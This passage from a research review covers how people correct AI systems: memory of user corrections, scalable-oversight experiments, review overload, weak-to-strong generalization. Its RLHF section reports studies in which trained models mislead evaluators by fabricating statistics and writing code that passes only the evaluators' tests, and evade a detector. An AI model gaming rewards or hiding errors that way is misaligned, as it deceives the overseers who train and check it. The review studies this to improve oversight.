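They also ran Semgrep, a program that looks for security weaknesses, on the saved code. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents had written more than 99% of the code, and 0.12 when people had written all of it. Users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, so similar rates of correction did not mean similarly safe code. Semgrep can flag harmless code and miss real faults, but it doesn't depend on users noticing problems.

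### Whether saved corrections prevent repeated mistakes

Many coding agents can read saved notes or instruction files at the start of a task. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this stops agents from repeating mistakes a user has already corrected. The researchers took 142 corrections from two months of one person's work and set aside 19 cases as new tasks. The tasks included 29 checks for the user's preferences, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files, but the task instructions didn't mention these preferences. The table shows the average results for six models.

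| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No saved preferences | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a memory product | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with automatic checks of the agent's work | 70.1% |

Saved rules helped, but agents given the right rule still broke it almost half of the time. Some repeated the rule in their plans and then didn't follow it. Giving agents only the relevant rules made no real difference, so the presence of other rules wasn't the main problem.

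The TellOnce system therefore turns a correction into a check where it can. It works out what rule the user wants and when it applies, then compares it with existing rules. A language model writes the check, along with examples of work that follows the rule, breaks it or falls outside its scope. The system uses the check only if it handles every example correctly. In later tasks, the check can block an action or make the agent revise its work.

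Zhou and colleagues also tested TellOnce with simulated users. On one set of office-style tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 100% of test rounds without memory, 55.5% when given the relevant rules as text, and 39.2% with the full system. Its task scores hardly changed. In a separate test with feedback about how to solve coding problems, the quality of its first attempts at new tasks rose only from 37.0 to 38.6.

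In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) report a larger improvement from rewriting corrections as short rules and supplying each one when it becomes relevant. They corrected an agent's work on one company and tested it on another. Compliance was 55% when the system retrieved passages from old conversations and 95% with their method. They designed both the method and the test. Each of the 71 scenarios also started with an empty memory, so the results don't show how well the method would work after a user had given hundreds of corrections.

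A single later success is weak evidence that an agent has learned. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested agents that saved lessons from their own mistakes, without a human teacher. After an agent fixed a mistake, the fix held on the next attempt 76.9% of the time with saved lessons and 52.4% of the time when the agent only tried again. A user who saw one good result could easily give a saved lesson too much credit.

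General instruction files have shown less benefit. Developers often put a file called AGENTS.md in a project to describe its tools and conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that files written by language models did not improve agents' performance. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no improvement in correctness across three Python projects, although its tests could have missed an improvement of up to 10 to 15 percentage points. Neither result rules out a benefit from a specific correction, because the researchers measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they repeated a mistake.

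Saved lessons can also cause new failures. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 coding tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. In attempts at these tasks with five different memory systems, saved notes visibly contributed to 115 failures. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program or at the wrong stage of the work. Sometimes it kept following a note even when the results of the current task contradicted it.

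## What happens to corrections when the AI outperforms its teacher?

Many of the teachers in the experiments so far could have found the right answer themselves, given enough time and attention. This becomes less common as AI systems improve. A teacher may not know enough to judge an answer. They may be able to judge any single answer, but not all the answers the system produces. Or they may be misled by a system that has become more convincing through training on people's approval.

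These problems need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers helps when there are too many answers to check, but not when no reviewer can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If training has made a system's errors more convincing, reviewers who used to judge its answers well may start to miss those errors.

### Supervising a model that knows more

Researchers studying this problem need some way to know the right answers, or they can't tell whether the teacher succeeded. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more about a task than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts check the results at the end.

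Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version that used known answers in place of the experts. They hired ten people through a data-labeling company. Five answered 100 exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. The other five answered 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could ask a chatbot anything they liked.

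With the chatbot's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. These figures exclude one person from each group who outscored the chatbot without help. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided, compared with 57% for the other four. On the stories, the figures were 89% and 49%. Excluding these people makes sense in a test of teachers who know less than the model, but it left only four people per task. Nobody trained the chatbot on people's answers, so the results don't show whether it would have learned anything from them.

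Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. People may have answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot said. Consistent with this, people were less likely to be right on the exam questions if they had sent the chatbot more than one message. Conversations that ended in a right answer contained an average of 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. A second dataset from the same researchers showed the same pattern.

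A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the chatbot gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets those 30 right, and 49 of the chatbot's answers to the other 70 are right. The total is 79, nine more than the chatbot would get alone, and the person never had to evaluate an argument. If the chatbot's accuracy rises to 95%, the same strategy scores 96.5, only 1.5 more than the chatbot alone. In both cases, the person accepts all of the chatbot's errors on the questions they can't answer.

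Recchia and colleagues conclude only that people's own knowledge "likely contributed" to the gain. People may also have sent more messages about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. The number of messages made no difference for the story questions, so the gain there probably has another explanation.

### Corrections that make things worse

Recchia and colleagues then ran a study with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer, then talked to a version of GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers told them that the AI was usually but not always right. When asked directly before the experiment, the AI had answered exactly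 three of each participant's four questions correctly.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% of the time afterwards. Accepting all of the AI's original answers would have made them right 75% of the time. A bonus for questioning the AI well made no significant difference.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer to it. But the overall score implies that in about 100 other cases, the AI had been right and the participant ended up wrong or undecided. If a developer had treated every final answer that differed from the AI's as a correction, those corrections would have removed 72 errors and introduced about 100.

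In signal detection terms, this is a hit rate of about 38% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.6. The teachers who checked the AI's scores in the EduPanel test had a d′ of about 1.1. Even 0.6 may overstate the participants' ability, because in 20 of the 72 successful cases the AI switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

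Recchia and colleagues doubt that skill at finding contradictions will help with more capable systems. A model that is consistently wrong, or that conceals its errors well, may not contradict itself.

### Seeing both sides

Before talking to the AI, half of the study's 192 participants read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer. The aim was to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

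Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. People who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who read both arguments were clearly more accurate. They also moved less towards the AI's answer in general.

This is promising, because a correction matters most when the AI is wrong. But Recchia and colleagues found the difference in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, so it needs a separate test. Reading both arguments also made participants' stated probabilities less accurate on average, probably because trusting an AI that is right three times out of four works fairly well.

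### More research, more confidence

Participants in the first study typically spent about seven minutes on a question and weren't allowed to look anything up. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to spend longer on research and let them search the internet. Few of the freelancers had experience in law or medicine. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, on subjects similar to those in the first study, and was paid $17.50 per question.

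For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

The extra questions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with the questions also did slightly worse. One reason may be the quality of the questions. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only about 40% of these questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

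Online research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. For example, an answer about contract law might accurately describe a real rule but apply it to a case it doesn't cover. Someone who looks up the rule will find that it exists, which seems to confirm the whole answer.

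Confirmation bias may not be the only cause. Questions that mislead a language model may also be ones where the most prominent search results are misleading, so people could have reached the same wrong answer without seeing GPT-4's. Ten other people researched the questions without any AI and were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored lower than almost all of those participants. The group is too small to show how much GPT-4's answer influenced the others, but it suggests that the choice of teacher can matter more than the help the teacher receives.

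Recchia and colleagues also tried to teach models people's skill at questioning and research. In the first study, they showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation, told it to imitate the person's strategy, and tested it on 72 other questions, of which it normally got 75% right. No participant's conversations raised this by the 10 points needed for the bonus. The best raised it to 84.9%, apparently because long exchanges gave the model more room to reconsider. After the second study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of research by the two most successful people, but the fine-tuned model did no better on new questions than the original did when asked directly.

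### Does a person plus an AI beat the AI?

A much larger body of evidence points the same way. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarize, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on who that was:

- When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both.
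- When the AI was better than people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

Combinations tended to lose accuracy on decisions but did better at creating content. Among only the studies from 2022 and 2023, there was no overall effect.

This pattern is to be expected, because as an AI makes fewer errors, a growing share of people's objections to its answers are mistaken unless their judgement improves too. Human correction may still be worthwhile once a system outperforms people, because average accuracy treats all errors alike, and stopping one dangerous answer may matter more than spoiling several trivial ones. But a developer shouldn't assume that people's changes to a better system's answers are improvements.

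### More changes than people can review

People can also fall behind an AI even when they are able to judge each of its answers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before the company merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

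The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

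The table shows what these percentages mean for every 100 pull requests the company used to have. The numbers are approximate.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more changes than before, but far more changes went through without a comment. A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviewers made up for much of the missing human feedback, and by the end they reviewed about 84% of pull requests.

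Reviewers didn't seem to be less careful with a change because an AI had written it; the problem was the number of changes. One study compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers didn't make unusually many follow-up fixes to AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet, and a reviewer who approves code without comment may have checked it and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked. The study also covered only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit its use, so other companies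 may see smaller effects.

When people silently approve changes instead of writing comments, an AI learning from them mainly loses the explanations of what was wrong. If a company trained an AI on which of its changes people had accepted, most of the examples would now come without an explanation, and many would be changes that nobody had reviewed.

Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 points lower. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", a name that suggests people who direct many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%.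 It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so AI can't fully explain the low rate.

### Proofs that take experts days to check

In mathematics, reviewers can face many answers that are each hard to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

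In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models had together solved "maybe eight of the problems" in the first round, but said they had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Some proofs overstated a published result they cited, and others contained a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. A reader who checks only the main argument would miss both kinds of error.

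Software can take over part of this work. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so precisely that a computer can verify each step. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, along with formal versions in Lean (Willison, 2026). A person then doesn't need to look for mistakes in the calculations, but still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

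Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. OpenAI had claimed that no one had made progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that experts spent days studying the nearly 250-page paper and found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent research without properly citing it. This correction depended on people who knew the field well, and a proof can need such a correction even if it passes every formal check.

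This kind of checking would be hard to keep up if the number of results grew. If an AI system produced 500 research manuscripts and an expert needed just two working days for each, one person would take about four years to read them all. Few mathematicians could judge more than a small part of them anyway, because experts on one problem are often not experts on the next.

### Training on approval can hide errors

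A teacher who lacks knowledge or time can fail to correct an AI's errors even if the AI has learned nothing about the teacher. RLHF adds another problem because it rewards a model for answers that people approve of. If people approve of some wrong answers, the model can earn more reward by making its errors harder to notice.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training, when nobody is trying to make the model mislead people. They used two small language models with about 7 billion weights each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Both had first learned their task by imitating examples.

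The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, using three rewards:

- For one version of the reading model, the reward came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments. These people had no time limit.
- For another version, the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two chatbots' answers.
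- For the programming model, software gave a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot study had shown that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

People then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups therefore knew their type of task well, and they earned more for correct judgements.

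| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. The most important change, shown in the last row, is that people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated this only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

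Accepting a wrong answer counts as missing an error, so the hit rate in the first column fell from 59% to about 35%. After training, people in that condition made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

The evaluators kept trying. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators, including 90% of the programmers, became less accurate, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

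### How the errors became harder to see

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often revealed that the answers were wrong. One argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the model invented or selected more convincing evidence. In one case, it made up statistics to support a wrong answer, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing with it.

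The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that could pass all the tests an evaluator thought of, usually three to five. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. But the original program often failed the evaluator's first test, so it was easier to recognize as wrong. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated structure, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs had become good at passing.

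This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone. Suppose it produces ten wrong programs, and a reviewer catches the six that fail an obvious test. Training makes programs like the other four more likely, because those four earned the reward. The next reviewer sees more of the errors that people tend to miss, even if the total number of errors is the same.

### How far the result applies

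The time limits can't explain the increase by themselves, because they were the same before and after training. Still, three minutes is very little for a long passage, and evaluators with an hour might have caught many of the errors. Longer limits in training wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem, since one of the reading rewards came from people who judged without a time limit. Wen and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbots in practice often spend only about a minute on an answer.

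The models were small and are now old. A more capable model might find it easier to earn approval by being right, or it might get better at hiding its errors, and this experiment can't show which. But limited ability doesn't fully explain why correctness barely rose. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards.

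The programming reward is the weakest part of the study, because it was a simplified imitation of human judgement. It was a reasonable imitation, since it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63). But a developer who already has dozens of tests for each problem would normally use more than the two easiest ones, so the result is more relevant to tasks where nobody has a complete set of tests. The objection applies less to the reading task, where both rewards came from people's judgements, one of them from a widely used source.

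The evaluators could also judge only whether each answer was right or wrong and say how sure they were. Asking them to mark the faulty step might have made them look more closely, or it might have led them to object confidently to correct steps. The researchers could measure the effect because both tasks had answers they could check. In advice, policy or open-ended research, where answers are harder to check, a rise in approval could be mistaken for progress for a long time.

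Existing detection methods may not reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues adapted a method for finding signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, with an AUC of 99.3%, but it did little better than guessing on the programming model from this experiment.

GPT-4o's sycophantic update suggests that training on approval can also go wrong in a much larger system, but the model's flattery was obvious within days. People are less likely to notice an error that a model has learned to make convincing, and if they rate it highly, the next round of training will reinforce it. Rewarding correctness instead of approval worked in Wen and colleagues' experiment because they already had the right answers, but a teacher who knows less than the AI doesn't have them.

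## Can an AI learn the right lesson from a less capable teacher?

A teacher who makes many mistakes may still be good enough if the learner already understands the subject. Suppose someone who learned some French at school marks a language model's translations as accurate or inaccurate. They can't teach the model any French, and some of their marks are wrong. But the model has trained on far more French than they will ever read, so it may only need to learn that they want accurate translations.

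In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) make this hopeful argument for AI systems in general. They reason that a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. A weaker teacher's labels then only have to get the model to use that representation. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a capable model trains on a weaker teacher's labels and ends up better than the teacher.

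The labels fit the rule "mark translations the way this person would" better than the rule "mark accurate translations", because the first rule also fits the person's mistakes. With unlimited examples, a learner that only matched its labels would copy its teacher perfectly, including those mistakes. A learner can do better than its teacher only if something other than the labels, such as its earlier training, favours accuracy.

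### Small models in place of people

Burns and colleagues tested the idea with a small language model in place of the human teacher:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task.
2. This teacher labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and a much larger model from the GPT-4 family trained on its labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Its score is the ceiling.

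They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (learner's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the learner 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A PGR of zero means the learner did no better than its teacher, and a negative one means it did worse. The PGR doesn't reflect the size of the gap between teacher and ceiling, so scores of 60%, 61% and 62% would also give 50%.

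| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest learners |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong as the learner |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

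The learners nearly always did better than their teachers, but the results were worst on the last task, the one developers use to train the reward model in RLHF.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by giving weight to the learner's own answers during training:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × learner's own answer

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the learner answers "true", which counts as 100%. Weighting the two equally (α = 0.5) gives a target of 65%, so training now pushes the learner towards "true". With the smallest teacher and the largest learner, this method raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%.

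The method strengthens whatever the learner already tends to answer, so it can backfire. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested it with GPT-2 as the teacher and a model with 14 billion weights as the learner. On one of three tests, the learner scored 62.2%, below its teacher's 64.9%.

### When mistakes average out

A learner can recover from many wrong labels if the mistakes are random. Suppose 60% of the labels are right and the errors are random. In a group of 100 similar examples, there is about a 97% chance that most of the labels are right, so a learner that treats the examples alike will usually learn the right answer.

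Now suppose the teacher is right about every short answer and wrong about every long one, and 60% of the answers are short. The labels are again 60% right, but more of them won't help. They only give the learner more evidence that the teacher treats long answers differently, and the learner can learn that pattern as easily as any other.

Burns and colleagues compared random mistakes with systematic ones on science questions, keeping the share of wrong labels the same. When the mistakes were random, the learner became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they followed a pattern the learner could reproduce exactly, it hardly improved on its teacher. In a similar test on other language tasks, learners quickly picked up the mistakes when the researchers put them all on the longest questions.

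The researchers also made copying as easy as possible by adding the teacher's opinion to each question. The average PGR fell from about 20% to almost zero with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% when training also gave weight to the learner's own answers. People do something similar when they tell a chatbot their opinion before asking for its own.

People's mistakes are often systematic. For example, crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, and training on approval can strengthen such patterns. A language model may also predict people's mistakes better than it predicts a smaller model's, because it learned from text that people wrote. In the experiments, larger learners copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the teachers are human.

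### Mistakes the learner can't reproduce

A learner may also improve on its teacher because it can't represent the teacher's mistakes. Suppose taxis charge £2 per kilometre, and a learner can represent only rules that set a fixed price per kilometre. Clara and David each teach one copy of the learner by labelling two trips with fares. Each copy chooses the price per kilometre that minimizes the total squared error on its labels.

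| | 1 km trip | 2 km trip | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fare | £2 | £4 | 0 |
| Clara's labels | £7 | £4 | 25 |
| Clara's learner (£3 per km) | £3 | £6 | 5 |
| David's labels | £4 | £8 | 20 |
| David's learner (£4 per km) | £4 | £8 | 20 |

No fixed price fits both of Clara's labels. Her learner differs from her by £4 on the first trip and £2 on the second, so the squared differences add up to 20. Its total squared error is also 20 lower than hers. David's mistake is to use the wrong fixed price, so his learner copies it exactly and is no more accurate than he is.

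Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the same relationship holds more generally:

learner's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between learner and teacher

Each term is an average squared difference. The proof treats the learner's choice as the nearest point to the teacher's labels within the set of rules it can learn, and then uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. It relies on these assumptions:

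- The learner can represent the right rule.
- The average of any two rules it can learn is also a rule it can learn, just as £3 per kilometre is the average of £2 and £4. This holds if training changes only the last layer of a network, but generally not if it changes all the weights.
- The learner finds the rule that best fits the teacher's labels over all cases.

A second theorem relaxes the first and last assumptions. It adds error terms that shrink as the learner gets closer to being able to represent the right rule and as it trains on more labels. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain closely matched the disagreement. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classifiers, using a different measure of disagreement.

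A developer can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, so the result could be useful for tasks where nobody can check the answers. But disagreement is a good sign only if the learner has fitted the teacher's labels as well as it can, because a learner that ignored its teacher would also disagree with it. If a large network can represent all of its teacher's mistakes and trains until it fits them, both the disagreement and the guaranteed gain are zero.

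### Accurate teachers and useful teachers

David is a more accurate teacher than Clara, with a total squared error of 20 to her 25, but his learner ends up with four times the error of hers. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this can happen with any learner in the family they study. The learner's error depends on how much of the teacher's error is left after the learner has trained on it. In one of their examples, two groups of teachers have the same average error, but the learner's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

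Their proofs cover linear learners with squared error, including, under some conditions, networks in which only the last layer changes. They don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, so they show that accuracy can be misleading but don't establish how often this happens.

Li and Cai also prove that, in general, nobody can identify the more useful teacher without some correct answers. They construct two situations that look identical to a developer who has only the teachers' labels. In one, a learner trained on the first teacher's labels does better than that teacher, and in the other it does worse. Charikar and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because the learner can't represent the right rule. A few correct answers can be enough to tell which teacher is more useful. In the taxi example, one receipt showing £2 for a 1 km trip would favour Clara's learner over David's.

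The earlier paper *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) also found that the better teacher doesn't always produce the better learner. Its teachers were sets of rules written by human experts for sorting texts, such as marking messages that contain certain words as spam. In tests of more than 1,000 combinations of teacher and learner on each of six datasets, rules with a higher F1 score didn't necessarily lead to a learner with a higher one.

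The precision of the rules (the share of their labels that were right) mattered more than their coverage (the share of texts they labeled). This is compatible with Li and Cai's result. The learner can still generalize from other texts when one has no label, but a wrong label teaches it something false. Precision can't be all that matters, though, because one teacher's mistakes can be easier for the learner to copy than another's, even if their labels are equally precise.

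This gives people correcting an AI a reason to skip cases they are unsure about, as long as the system doesn't treat a skipped case as approved.

### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

In most of Burns and colleagues' experiments, the teacher labeled the same kind of examples it had learned from. People who correct a new AI system often can't count on familiar kinds of examples. A radiologist used to one type of scanner, for instance, may misread images from another.

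*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of distribution shift with image classifiers. The teacher had learned from ordinary photos but labeled distorted ones for the learner. For 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion, the learner was less accurate than its teacher. On ordinary photos, Burns and colleagues had measured PGRs of 58% and 42% for two image classifiers.

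Jeon and colleagues found that teachers trained in the same way differed much more in accuracy on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Their method, RAVEN, therefore uses several teachers. The learner first trains on examples that all the teachers label the same way. Training then alternates between updating the learner and adjusting the teachers' weights, giving more weight to teachers whose labels fit the learner's predictions. RAVEN did over 30% better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, even though it had no correct answers to check the teachers' labels against.

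Li and Cai's proof means that no method can learn the right lesson from a less capable teacher in every case. RAVEN's first step assumes that teachers who agree are probably right. If they share a mistake, such as trusting an answer because it is written confidently, the learner will start from that mistake and may give the most weight to the teachers who make it most consistently.

### Choosing which labels to trust

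A developer with one weak teacher can try to keep only its reliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of a teacher's labels was right, based on the teacher's internal activity when it produced the label. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, used it to rate the teacher's labels for five other sets, and then trained learners on the highest-rated labels.

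The table shows average accuracy on the five tests for the largest learner in each of two model families.

| | OLMo2, 13 billion weights | Qwen3, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Learner before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| After training on randomly chosen labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| After training on the teacher's most confident labels | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| After training on labels the filter selected | 80.9% | 87.1% |
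| After training on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Filtered labels worked about as well as correct ones for both learners. Nearly all of OLMo2's improvement came from the filtering, while Qwen3 got most of its improvement from randomly chosen labels, even though the teacher was wrong almost half the time.

The Qwen3 figures also show a weakness of PGR. This learner was already so far ahead of its teacher before any training that it would have had a PGR of 78%. A high PGR therefore doesn't prove that the teacher taught the learner anything. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring improvement from the learner's own starting point.

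The reported results for chess and maths are similar. In maths, the teacher solved under 5% of the test problems. A learner with 8 billion weights improved from 18.9% to 26.6% with filtered labels and to 27.4% with correct ones. But unfiltered labels raised it to 26.0%, so the filter added little.

The filter got worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Developers also can't apply it directly to people, because it relies on a model's internal activity. They would need another sign of reliability, such as how often a person's earlier corrections had been right. People's own confidence may be a poor substitute, because looking things up made freelancers in the research experiment more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

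Lang and colleagues take the opposite approach and predict which questions the learner can answer correctly. The learner trains on its own answers to those questions. For the rest, it trains on the teacher's labels, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the teacher, this raised the PGR from 46% to 65% on science questions, but only from 4% to 15% on yes/no reading questions. Much of the gap remained, and the method also needs questions with known answers to learn from.

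### Easy lessons for hard tasks

Part of the filter's success may come from selecting easier questions, which a weak teacher is more likely to get right. People could do the same by correcting only what they can judge and relying on the learner to apply the lesson to harder cases, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did well on hard ones, sometimes as well as models trained on hard questions. They measured difficulty in seven ways, six of them based on how hard questions are for people, such as the school grade a question was meant for. Hard questions also cost more to label and are mislabeled more often, so easy ones can be the better training data even when the goal is to do well on hard ones.

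Later results were less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. The further apart the training and test questions were in difficulty, the less the training helped, whether the test questions were harder or easier. Burns and colleagues had seen a similar limit in chess. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

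The studies may disagree partly because they measure difficulty differently. The later one estimated it from how models performed, and a question that is easy for people can be hard for a model. Difficulty for people is the more relevant measure when the teachers are human, which favours Hase and colleagues' result. But the hard questions in all these tests had known answers and are much easier to judge than a new proof that takes experts days to check.

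### Do people's labels work the same way?

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested labels from real people on a task where models do better. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and correctly identified the man's post about 60% of the time on the test examples. A language model reached about 80% when its prompt contained correctly labeled examples, but scored well below that when the examples had the annotators' labels.

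This is direct evidence that people's labels can leave a model's ability unused. But the prompt contained only 48 labeled examples, and the annotators had labeled 53.8% of them correctly, barely better than chance. The result doesn't show whether the problem was the kind of mistakes they made or how many they made.

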